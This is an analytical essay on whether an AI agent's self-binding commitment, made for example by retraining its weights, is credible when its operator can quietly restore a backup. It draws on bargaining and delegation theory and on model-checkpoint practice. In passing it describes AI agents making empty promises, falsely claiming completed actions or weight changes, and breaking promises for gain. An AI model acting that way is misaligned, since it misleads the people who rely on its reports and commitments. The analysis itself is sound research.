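# Operator backups and the credibility of commitments made by AI agents

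## Self-binding by an AI agent and the operator behind it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks such as buying goods, booking services, and negotiating with people or other agents. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and controls which version is in service. Operators usually keep earlier copies of their agents and can restore them. Getting somebody to believe a promise is an old problem in game theory, and an agent could try to solve it by changing itself so that it can no longer break its word. But the operator can restore a copy from before the change, and anyone who relied on the change may then be dealing with an agent that never underwent it.

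### Giving up options

A credible commitment is a stated course of action that others have good reason to expect a party to carry out, even when breaking it would benefit that party at the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what may go wrong when many AI agents interact, distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor commits by binding itself, so that it cannot go back on its word or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through, so an actor may bind itself completely and still not be believed.

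The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why anyone would want to be bound in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Giving up the option to pay more helps the buyer, because the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

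Schelling recognized that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the bet is binding only to the extent that the seller can't reach the third party. Some of his other examples avoid this problem by taking control away from the person under pressure, like the time lock on a bank vault, or the sign on a truck announcing that the driver does not control the alarm. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then spent five years seeing it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

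A promise, unlike a threat, is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who needs it whenever they don't control the last move. Schelling described the "right" to be sued as a legal privilege of corporations, because a firm that nobody can sue will find it hard to borrow. An AI agent has no such right, because the law does not generally recognise it as a person that must answer for a breach (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026, *Proof-Carrying Contracts*), though the people or companies behind it may be liable.

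*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates commitments that a party can make alone, by moving first, sinking costs or destroying its own options, from those that rest on some social arrangement (reputation, a trusted authority, contracts or hardware). An agent that rewrites itself seems to belong in the first group, because it appears to need nobody's help.

### How an agent might bind itself

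Self-binding means that an agent changes itself so that it will later do what it said it would, even if it would otherwise prefer not to. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a future AI that changes its own goals for this purpose. The AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Giving her the reward afterward would only leave the AI worse off, so Alice doesn't expect to receive it and treats the AI badly. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, Alice would believe the promise, and the AI would be better off even by its old goals. In their account, the change makes sense only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its goals.

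The paper also gives a reason to doubt reputation as a substitute. An agent that can rewrite itself loses less by ruining its reputation, since it can alter itself again and ask for renewed trust. In the story that opens the paper, the altered AI worries that its past self planted a hidden mechanism to restore its old goals, and searches itself for one. An ordinary backup would restore those goals without any hidden mechanism, and someone other than the agent holds it.

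An agent built on a language model can bind itself most thoroughly through further training that alters its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. *SIA* (2026) already describes a system that improves itself by updating both its weights and the code around them. An agent could also rewrite its standing instructions to say that it must deliver at the agreed price. This would bind it only weakly, because instructions are text, and Ciliberto and colleagues stress that text alone cannot make an agent comply. They regard training as better but still no guarantee, and their own remedy is to leave the agent unchanged and put a checking program between it and the world.

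The agent could also write a vow into its memory. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a kind of system in which both the agent and its host software can add entries to the memory store, and a retrieval step selects some of them for the model's next prompt. If the vow isn't selected, it has no effect on the model's response to that prompt.

Finally, an agent could publish its code and let others see for themselves what it will do.

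### Two programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied this last method most closely. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two programmers who must each decide whether to open some of their own disk space to public use. If both open it, each gets a payoff *a*; if neither does, each gets *d*. If only one does, that programmer gets *b* and the other gets *c*. Because *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each programmer does better by keeping the space closed, whatever the other does, so both get *d*, though both would prefer *a*.

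Suppose each player submits a program instead of a choice, and each program can read the other's text. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets *a*. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most *d*. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that the method extends to any game and can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to.

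*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. This approach is brittle, since a one-character difference between two otherwise equivalent programs ends the cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines more robust designs. One of them cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does in the simulation.

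All of this assumes that the program a player shows is the program that will run. That is true in Tennenholtz's set-up because one computer receives both files, compares them and runs them. Suppose a player could show the matching program, wait for the comparison, and then run a different program that defects. The other side would cooperate, and the cheating player would get *c* rather than the *d* that an open deviation would have brought. Since *c* is more than *a*, the player gains by cheating, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

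*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code that someone can modify after inspection as one difficulty for commitments of this kind. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, from a cryptographer's perspective, that someone can hold a valid proof that some code is safe and still have no assurance that the agent they are dealing with is running that code.

Language models raise a further obstacle because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) wrote in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that such transparency was inaccessible to the systems of the time. In the experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), programs that were more transparent to one another cooperated more, but these were toy programs, and the paper leaves the extension to large neural networks for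 future work.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the ways advanced AI systems might commit to one another and finds serious drawbacks in each. Systems could have designs that others can read, but current systems are opaque, and even a legible agent might have changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A far more capable arbitrator could vouch for everyone's intentions, but this might cost more than the gains from trade. Systems could vouch for one another in chains (A trusts B because they share components, B trusts C because of their history), but only where such links happen to exist. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but too rigid for most contracts. Delegating to a party with different incentives helps only if the delegation is itself credible. A good record is weak evidence of how a system will behave when the stakes rise, because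 a system with long-term plans would behave honestly while the stakes were low.

The parties Leskelä considers are AI systems acting for themselves, so the worry is mostly about what the other system may be hiding. With the agents in use today, a simpler worry is that each has an operator.

### Who controls which part

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the underlying model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and software scaffolding. *Phronix* (2026) describes the model as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls except what the surrounding software puts back into the prompt. That software, often called the harness, selects the memories and tools the model sees, executes the actions it proposes, and enforces permissions. Six parts matter to the question of who can undo a change.

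| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | The operator, or an outside provider if the operator rents the model |
| Instructions | Standing text that goes before every call to the model | The operator; the agent too, if the operator lets it edit them |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | The agent and the host software write entries; the operator runs the store |
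| Surrounding software | Runs the agent's loop and enforces its permissions | The operator |
| Credentials | Keys and passwords with which the agent pays, signs and logs in | The operator, whose host software holds them; the issuer can usually revoke them |
| Routing | Sends each request to one version of the agent | The operator, and the provider for a rented model |

The agent appears in the right-hand column only because the operator gave it access. The same would be true of weights if an operator let an agent train itself.

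Routing can change the model behind an agent without any action by the operator or the agent. Anthropic states in its documentation that, from the 4.6 generation of Claude models onwards, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not update. Some older short names instead lead to the most recent dated snapshot, so an operator who uses one of them can end up with a different model.

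Swapping the model also leaves most of the agent in place. *Context Engineering* (2026) presents this as convenient for engineers, because the control logic, tools, memory and policies do not depend on which language model runs underneath. It is a drawback for a counterparty, the person, firm or other agent who must decide whether to rely on the commitment. An agent with the same name, bank account and notes on the deal may have different weights from the agent that made the promise.

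### Promises with nothing behind them

Many promises by current agents fail earlier, because the agent has no means of keeping them. A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. Unlike a broken promise, an empty one can be detected when it is made, from the reply and the agent's configuration.

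The researchers gave language models 293 requests that invite a promise, such as to set a reminder, watch for an event, have someone call back, send a summary tomorrow, or remember an allergy next time. They tested the models in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator, that do not help a model act later. The other three each added to the basic tools one way to act later: a scheduler, a memory across sessions, or a way to pass the job to human staff. Each set-up ran with and without a short paragraph telling the model what it could do after its reply ended. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 replies, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced another 5,860.

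With no tools and no explanatory paragraph, the four small models failed in 45.9% of replies, making an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have already done something in 8.7%. The worst of them, Ministral 3 14B, failed in 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% and made no false claim in any set-up; mostly it declined openly or told users how to get the result themselves. The small models' failure rate fell to 14.8% when a scheduler was added, 28.8% when memory was added, and 23.7% when the hand-over to staff was added. Even with a scheduler available, 7.6% of the promises that needed a call to it came without one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. The explanatory paragraph cut failures to 25.0% where the model had no tools, but made no difference where it had a scheduler.

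The headline rate is probably too high. Tang and colleagues wrote templates for just over half of the requests, and these led to failures about twice as often as requests taken from real voice-assistant commands (51.7% against 26.2%). Their automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators thought harmless; discounting all such cases leaves a rate of at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol judged every reply, including its own. These problems don't eliminate the gap between the small models and the frontier model.

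Whether an agent's commitment is empty depends on the set-up, which the operator chooses. An agent with no access to its own training could tell a client that it had altered its weights, and a client who saw only the chat could not tell that this was false. Tang and colleagues also mention separate work in which models broke public promises they could have kept, because they gained by breaking them. Self-binding should prevent this second kind of failure.

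### The supplier's agent

Suppose a supplier uses an AI agent to sell its goods. A client wants to place an order at a price fixed today, and the agent asks for full payment in advance. The client hesitates because the agent, once paid, could demand a surcharge or sell the goods to a higher bidder. So the agent trains its own weights until it will deliver at the agreed price once a client has prepaid, whatever offers come in later, and it shows the client evidence of the change. The client pays and is exposed until delivery. This period is the time at risk. Assume for now that the change is real and works as described, and that no court or escrow account backs the deal.

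The supplier is the operator, and it holds a copy of the agent from the day before the change. The changed agent is the bound version, and the copy is an earlier version. Restoring means putting an earlier version back into service.

Chan and colleagues observe that if a commitment device works by modifying an agent's weights, the user can shut the agent down. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, some commitments by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and those who deploy agents might claim to run one kind of agent while using another. Backups make intervention easier to hide than a shutdown does, because the agent keeps running without the commitment. The full argument has five premises.

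1. The commitment is worth something only if the bound version is the one that acts. The client gains nothing from the alteration if another version handles the delivery.
2. The operator decides which version acts. The supplier runs the servers, the surrounding software and the routing.
3. Earlier copies exist, including at least one from before the alteration.
4. Restoring one is cheap and removes the binding. The earlier version has the old weights, and with them the old readiness to ask for more money.
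5. The operator may gain by restoring, and the counterparty cannot rule it out. If the market price has gone up since the client paid, the supplier profits from an agent that will renegotiate, and the client sees only the messages that the agent sends.

The agent's commitment is therefore no more credible than the operator's. The supplier can release the agent from its commitment, just as the third party in Schelling's bet on the house could release the buyer. The seller of the house had to pay for that release, but the supplier has its own reason to grant it.

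The agent's promise can be no more credible than the supplier behind it, but a client with good reason to trust the supplier can trust the promise too. For that client, the alteration may even be worth having, because it guards against an agent that would otherwise raise the price without the supplier wanting it to. The alteration doesn't give a client a reason to trust the supplier if they had none already.

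## What game theory says about an agent that can be secretly replaced

The supplier's agent has altered its weights so that it will deliver at the agreed price, and the client must decide whether to pay in advance. Suppose each side gets 0 if there is no deal and 4 if the client prepays and the agent keeps its promise. If the client prepays and the supplier then restores an earlier version of the agent, and that version breaks the deal, the client loses 6 and the supplier gets 9 minus *k*, the cost of restoring.

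| Outcome | Client | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Client prepays, bound version delivers | 4 | 4 |
| Client prepays, supplier restores an earlier version | −6 | 9 − *k* |

### Solving the example backwards

Game theorists solve a game like this by working backward from the last decision, which is the supplier's. Once it has the client's money, the supplier gets 4 by leaving the bound version in service and 9 − *k* by restoring, so it restores if *k* is below 5. A client who knows that *k* is below 5 expects to lose 6 and doesn't pay. Both sides end up with 0, though both would have preferred the deal.

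A client will rarely know *k* exactly. Let *q* be the client's estimate of the probability that the supplier will restore. Prepaying is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 0.4. A client who thinks *k* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 puts *q* at 0.5 and refuses to prepay. A supplier whose *k* is 8 would never restore, but it loses the sale too, because the client can't distinguish it from suppliers that would.

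Neither condition includes the agent's sincerity. Both assume the best case, in which the alteration is real and the bound version would always deliver. Doubts about the agent can only lower the limit on *q*. Suppose the alteration worked with probability 0.9, and an agent on which it failed would always break the deal. The client would then need *q* to be below one third. No improvement in the agent can raise the limit above 0.4.

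If the agent had never altered itself, the supplier could have broken the deal and kept the full 9. Now the supplier must first undo the change, at a cost of *k*, which leaves it 9 − *k*. So even if the agent changes its own mind as thoroughly as it can, the commitment this adds is worth exactly *k*.

### Hiring someone in order to commit

Economists study a similar problem, in which a person or firm (the principal) has somebody else (the agent or delegate) act for them. A principal may want a delegate whose incentives differ from their own, because such a delegate can credibly commit to actions the principal would not take.

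*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a bargaining example. A proposer can make a low offer, which leaves $5 for the proposer and $1 for the responder, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who decides personally will accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

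The responder can instead hire a delegate whose contract pays only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer who has read this contract makes the high offer. The responder then gets $5 minus the cost of hiring, and gains overall if hiring costs less than $4 in total.

The supplier is the principal, and the weights serve as the contract because they fix what the delegate will do. Fershtman and Kalai distinguish incentive delegation, where the delegate gets a pay scheme and works out what to do, from instructive delegation, where the delegate gets a strategy to follow. Retrained weights are closer to instructions. In either case, the other side has to know which terms are in force.

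### Terms that the other side cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit anyone when outsiders can't observe it. Under certain conditions it can't. The game played by delegates then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game that the principals would have played themselves. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone.)

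The other side responds to the contract they expect, and a secret contract can't change that expectation. The principal therefore chooses the terms that work best given what the other side will do. The principal would have acted the same way in person, so hiring the delegate doesn't change the outcome.

The client can't see which version of the agent will handle the delivery, so the choice of version works like a secret contract. If the client is going to prepay, the supplier does best with a version that demands a surcharge. When *k* is below 5, the only Nash equilibrium outcome is no deal, as it would be if the supplier sold its goods without an agent.

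Katz's conditions are fairly strict. Everyone must know, and know that everyone else knows, that some contract solves the usual problems of employing people, such as motivating them and sharing risk with them. The principal and the delegate must also have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms the principal chose only to motivate the delegate or share risk may also commit the delegate. For example, a firm might pay its salespeople by volume to keep them working, and rivals could guess from this that the salespeople will fight hard for every order.

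An AI agent draws no wage and bears no financial risk, so this exception helps less. The nearest equivalent is a supplier with its own reasons to keep the bound version. For example, the training run that produced the bound version may also have fixed an expensive fault, which would return if the supplier restored the earlier version. The client could then rely on the supplier to keep the bound version without trusting its word, because the loss from the fault would be part of *k*.

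### Why unseen commitments suit threats better than promises

Later work qualified Katz's result. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation pays even though the other side can't observe it and the principal could have played in person. The benefit depends on the type of delegation, whether the game may be repeated, and the probability that the other side observes the delegation.

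Koçkesen and Ok point out that outsiders can often see whether they face a delegate, even if they can't see the contract, and that this alone may be informative. Nobody would pay a delegate to accept a low offer that they would have accepted themselves, so a proposer who meets a delegate should infer that the contract is tough and make the high offer. Economists call this reasoning forward induction.

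The proposer need not draw this inference. There is also an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody, because a proposer who met a delegate would think the contract at least 20% likely to be weak and would still make the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok exclude this equilibrium by restricting what a player may reasonably believe after a surprise. If there is even a tiny chance that the proposer sees the contract, the equilibrium with delegation also survives if we repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the analysis to games in which both players can sign such contracts.

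This would be encouraging for the supplier if its agent were making a threat. In the bargaining example, the delegate would refuse a low offer, which would hurt the responder. But the offer is high, so the delegate accepts it and the responder never has a reason to regret the contract. The supplier's agent is making a promise, so it has to act against the supplier's interest when everything goes to plan, by delivering the goods after the client has paid.

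Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why this difference matters. An unseen contract can make a delegate act against the principal's interest only at points the game never reaches in equilibrium, because anywhere else the two could gain by choosing different terms. Their later paper, *Commitment without Reputation* (2013), finds that unobservable contracts can support a wide range of outcomes even when the parties can renegotiate, as long as the player who moves second responds in their own best interest to what the first player actually does. Delivering at the agreed price does not meet this condition when *k* is below 5.

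The client can't use the proposer's reasoning either. If the supplier visibly spends money on the training run that binds its agent, the client can't infer that the supplier means to keep the result. A supplier that plans to restore the backup expects 9 − *k* from the prepayment, which is more than the 4 that an honest supplier expects, so any training bill large enough to deter the dishonest supplier would already have deterred the honest one.

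### Changing the terms in secret

So far we have assumed that a contract stays in force once signed. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) contrasts contracts with capital investment as ways for a firm to commit. A firm can't easily reverse its investment in a factory, but the parties to a contract can cancel it whenever they both want to.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, analyzed a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract commits the firm to high output if the competitor enters. Once the competitor has entered, however, the firm and its workers may both prefer to cut output, and nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the competitor can foresee the new agreement, so the contract does not deter it from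 entering.

Some deterrence survives if the firm or the workers know something the other side doesn't. A firm that asks its workers to accept lower output may be telling the truth about its costs, or it may only want better terms. The workers can't tell which, so some output cuts that would have helped both sides don't happen, and output stays higher than it would under full information.

An entry game in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* shows how partial this protection is. A competitor that enters the market loses 1 if the established firm fights and gains 2 if the firm gives way. Once the competitor has entered, the firm always prefers to give way, but fighting costs some firms more than others, and only the firm knows its own cost. A contract that nobody could renegotiate would make both high-cost and low-cost firms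 fight. If the contract can be renegotiated, a high-cost firm must give way. Even if a low-cost firm still fights, the competitor stays out only if it thinks the firm is more than two-thirds likely to be low-cost.

*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two principals who publicly announce contracts with their delegates but can always rewrite them in secret. The delegates, who have private information about themselves, then play against each other. Whether the announcements commit anyone depends on whether the delegates' actions are strategic complements (as when one firm's price rise makes it worthwhile for its rival to raise prices too) and on whether a rival's action directly helps or harms the principal. Commitment can survive secret renegotiation in this model, but an outsider would need to know a good deal about the market to tell whether it had.

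In Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2008 paper, the obstacle to renegotiation is that the principal can't see what the other side has done. In one of their examples, the principal is a responder for whom a low offer is worth 1 and a high offer 2. The delegate collects the value of any offer it accepts, but owes the responder 2 for accepting and 0.5 for refusing. It refuses a low offer because it would lose 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by refusing. Both could do better if the responder agreed to take less than 2 for accepting. But the responder can't verify that the offer was low, and a delegate who had received a high offer would also have reason to say it was low. The responder therefore insists on 2, and the threat to refuse low offers remains credible.

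This doesn't work in every game. In another, very similar example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, the delegate can propose a new contract that pays the principal 2.5 whatever the other side has done. The principal expected 2 under the old contract, so they accept without needing to know what happened, and the commitment fails. Gerratana and Koçkesen also cite work by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo in which renegotiable contracts keep some force because the principal and the delegate can't simply compensate each other with money.

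### A delegate that nobody has to ask

In all of this work on renegotiation, a commitment survives because one party to the contract can refuse to change it. The workers doubt the firm's story, or the responder doubts the delegate's, so the old terms stay in force. A human delegate must agree to new terms, and may hold out for a share of the gain.

A supplier that restores an earlier version of its agent only has to pay *k*. It doesn't need the bound version to agree to the change or to believe anything the supplier says. Nor does it have to leave the agent as well off as before, as a principal would when renegotiating with a person. Restoring an AI agent is therefore closest to the case without any obstacles to renegotiation, where Gerratana and Koçkesen find that a contract achieves nothing that the principal couldn't have achieved in person.

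Replacing a human delegate isn't quite the same either, because a dismissed salesperson, unlike an agent that is no longer running, can warn the client that the firm has gone back on its word.

Restoring a backup also removes much of the advantage that threats had over promises. Suppose Schelling's house buyer sends an AI agent trained to walk away from any price above $16,000. If the seller asks for $18,000 and allows a day to think, the buyer can restore a version that will accept, since the house is worth $20,000 to him. A seller who foresees this will ask for $18,000. The threat is stronger if the offer expires within seconds, before the buyer can step in. The supplier's promise rarely has this protection, because the period in which it could be broken may last for weeks.

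An operator could shut itself out of its agent's negotiations to try to recreate the ignorance that protects commitments in Gerratana and Koçkesen's example. This might help the house buyer, who wouldn't know when a restore was worth making, but it wouldn't help the supplier, which knows that any client who has prepaid is worth overcharging.

Other people may still have to agree to the restore. A supplier that rents its model depends on the provider to serve the earlier version, and someone on the supplier's staff has to carry out the restore. If those people would refuse, the results on renegotiation become relevant again, but the client would then be relying on those people and not on the agent's altered weights.

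### When the client's view is slightly unreliable

Suppose the supplier had to choose a version before the client paid and could not change it afterwards. The client could then inspect the agent before paying. One might expect an inspection that is right 99% of the time to be nearly as good as a perfect one.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) models a leader who moves first and a follower who may observe that move incorrectly. In this model, even a very small chance of error eliminates the leader's advantage from committing.

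Suppose the client is certain that the supplier has chosen the bound version. The client will then treat a bad inspection result as a mistake and prepay anyway. But if the client prepays whatever the inspection shows, the supplier should choose the version that breaks the deal. The client's certainty therefore can't be part of an equilibrium. If both sides play pure strategies, meaning that neither chooses at random, the only equilibrium outcome is no deal.

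In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with certain probabilities. If mixed strategies are allowed and the observation error is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

The same is true of the supplier's game. If inspections are wrong 1% of the time and restoring costs nothing, there is an equilibrium in which the supplier chooses the bound version about 99.3% of the time. The client always prepays after a good result and prepays about 44% of the time after a bad one. The supplier expects about 3.98 from either version, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. Each side gets nearly the 4 that perfect inspection would have given it. Making no deal is still an equilibrium, and van Damme and Hurkens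 needed a separate theory of how players choose between equilibria to argue for the better one.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran an experiment with economics students in Berlin to test this disagreement. Twenty leaders and twenty followers played a game much like Bagwell's for five rounds under each of three conditions, with an error rate of 0, 1% or 10%. No pair met twice. Bagwell's prediction implies that leaders should stop committing once there is any error. But with 1% error, the number of leaders who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last, and with 10% error it rose from 7 to 14.

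These were small groups playing a simple game for modest sums, but the pattern is clear enough to doubt that slight errors ruin commitment in practice. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a compatible theoretical result for games with many players. Except for unusual combinations of payoffs, a small error in observation leaves approximately intact at least one of the outcomes that backward reasoning predicts under perfect observation.

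Observing the leader's move may also be costly, as inspecting a large neural network surely would be. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), even a small observation cost makes equilibrium payoffs in many standard games the same as if nobody could observe the move. A follower who is sure what they would find won't pay to look, and the leader can exploit this. But the paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can choose how precise an observation to buy.

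For the client, an inspection doesn't have to be perfect or free, but its timing is a larger difficulty. In Huck and Müller's experiment, the leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, which the experimenters sealed before the followers responded. But the supplier can change its choice after the client has paid, however good the inspection was.

### Would inspecting the network be enough?

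Some people are more optimistic about inspection and expect that one advanced AI system will be able to verify another's commitments by examining its neural network, because it may be easier to find bad intentions in a network than to hide them. The examiner could do this without understanding the network's inner workings, by running a copy in simulated situations where it would gain from betrayal and observing what it does. If this works, an agent could make a credible commitment by letting others examine its network.

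An examination could turn a deal that the client should refuse into a good one. Let *s* be the chance that the bound version would keep its promise, and assume that every other version would break it. The client gets what they paid for with probability *s*(1 − *q*), which must be above 0.6 for prepaying to be worthwhile. Suppose the client trusts the supplier fairly well and puts *q* at 0.1. If an examination raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of prepaying rises from −1.5 to 2.1.

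But if *q* is 0.5, prepaying is worth −1 even when *s* is 1. Examining the network can raise *s* to 1, but it gives the client no information about *q*.

A more careful version of the optimistic view requires the agent to have first committed to *using the network that others examine*, for instance through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can rewrite. The view is right under that condition, but the condition assumes that the supplier can't restore an earlier version. If the supplier publishes a digital fingerprint of the bound version's weights on a blockchain, it can't later claim that it promised to use a different network, but its servers can still run an earlier version.

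If the goods could be released only on the instructions of the network the client had examined, and the supplier could not bypass this requirement, the supplier would no longer control which version acts. The client could then rely on what the examination had found.

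## Which copies of a model an operator keeps, and why

The supplier can put an earlier version of its agent back into service only if a copy of that version still exists. One nearly always exists when the supplier changes the agent, because a training run loads the weights from one file and writes the result to a new one. The old file remains unless somebody deletes it, and operators have several reasons not to.

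Engineers often adjust a large model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the supplier's agent bound itself this way, the bound version is the old version plus an adapter, and the supplier can get the old agent back by running the model without the adapter. If the agent was built on an open-weight model, anyone can download the original weights again, and the supplier would only have to repeat whatever adjustments it had made before the binding to restore the old agent.

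### Six kinds of copy

Operators keep copies of a model for different purposes and for very different lengths of time. The periods below are rough because each operator sets its own.

| Copy | What it is | How long operators usually keep it | Is it older than the self-binding change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Weights plus the working data needed to continue training | Minutes to days; a few for much longer | Yes, if it comes from the original training |
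| Release version | A finished model in the registry, the operator's catalogue of versions it can put into service | Months or years, often past retirement | Yes, for every version released before the change |
| Serving replica | The weights as loaded on one machine that answers requests | Until the machine loads another version | Only on machines that still run the old version |
| Agent snapshot | The state of a running agent, such as its memory and its progress on a task | Hours to weeks | Only if it dates from before the change |
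| Off-site backup | A copy in another building or region | Weeks to years, on a schedule | Yes, until the schedule removes it |
| Long-term archive | A copy on cheap, slow storage | Years, or indefinitely | Almost always |

The release version matters most to the client because it is the agent that was in service the day before the change, already tested and ready to run. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its list of the models customers can still use, indicates roughly how long such versions last. Claude 3 Haiku, whose version name carries a date in March 2024, stayed in service until April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.1 lasted a year. Older versions also remain available alongside newer ones. In late November 2026, the list showed five active versions of Opus. Requests to a retired model fail, but retirement only means that Anthropic no longer serves it.

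Serving replicas are the most visible copies of a model, but a client can learn the least from them. Lockwood's *LLM training without a parallel file system* describes how each machine that answers requests loads the weights from shared storage, and how operators may swap models in and out as demand changes. *Model weight preservation*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, points out that preserving every running copy would be prohibitively expensive because the hardware could not then run newer models, whereas storing the weights on some hardware is much cheaper. Even if the supplier proved to the client that all its machines had switched to the bound version, the client would still know nothing about the file in storage.

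An agent snapshot needn't contain any weights, so it usually matters only for weaker kinds of self-binding, such as a vow the agent writes into its memory. A snapshot from last week may lack a vow written since then.

### Why training needs checkpoints and then deletes them

A large model usually trains on thousands of processors that work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, or weights, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). The run had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. Without checkpoints, Meta would have had to restart training from the beginning after each failure.

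Saving a checkpoint also takes time, so engineers have to choose how often to do it. Let *c* be the time that one save takes, *t* the time between saves and *f* the rate of failures. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

*c*/*t* + *f t*/2.

The total loss is smallest when *t* = √(2*c*/*f*). For Meta's run, Epoch AI puts *c* at about 2.5 seconds, which makes the best interval about four minutes and the total loss about 2.1% of training time. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, uses a rule of thumb of 20 checkpoints between expected failures. For a cluster of 16,000 processors, this gives 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes.

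Each checkpoint is much larger than the model inside it, because resuming training also requires the optimizer state, a running record for each weight that the training method uses to decide the next adjustment. In MLCommons's benchmark, a checkpoint for a model with one trillion parameters takes 15 terabytes (TB), of which the optimizer state accounts for 13.2. A model the size of Meta's needs 5.29 TB per checkpoint. Keeping every checkpoint, at 155 a day for 54 days, would require about 44,000 TB of storage, which would cost close to $1 million a month at ordinary cloud prices. A company that trains such models could afford this, but it would be paying to store thousands of partly trained models, each only minutes of training apart from the next.

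So engineers automate deleting old checkpoints. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) describes a Google Cloud system in which each machine saves checkpoints to its own memory. The system copies them to other machines and regularly backs some of them up to permanent storage. Once every machine has saved the newest checkpoint, the system deletes older ones, except those it is still backing up. Lockwood describes a similar arrangement in which a copy goes to shared storage about every ten minutes, so the developer can keep many checkpoints long-term.

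This deletion doesn't help the client much, because it removes intermediate versions of a model saved during training, which the supplier has no use for. The supplier would want to restore the finished version it previously had in service.

### What recovery plans require

Organizations plan for the loss of a system by setting two targets. The recovery point objective is how much recent work they are willing to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long they are willing to be without the system. In Lockwood's arrangement, a catastrophic failure may lose up to ten minutes of training, which would satisfy a recovery point objective of ten minutes. Messer and Kakurin's system is designed to shorten recovery time as well. Reading the last checkpoint and distributing it to all the machines used to take Google's customers up to 30 minutes, and the new system can restore a job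 across thousands of machines in under a minute.

Neither target requires an operator to keep older copies. Once the supplier has backed up the bound version, it could meet both targets with that copy alone, and a client might hope it would keep no others.

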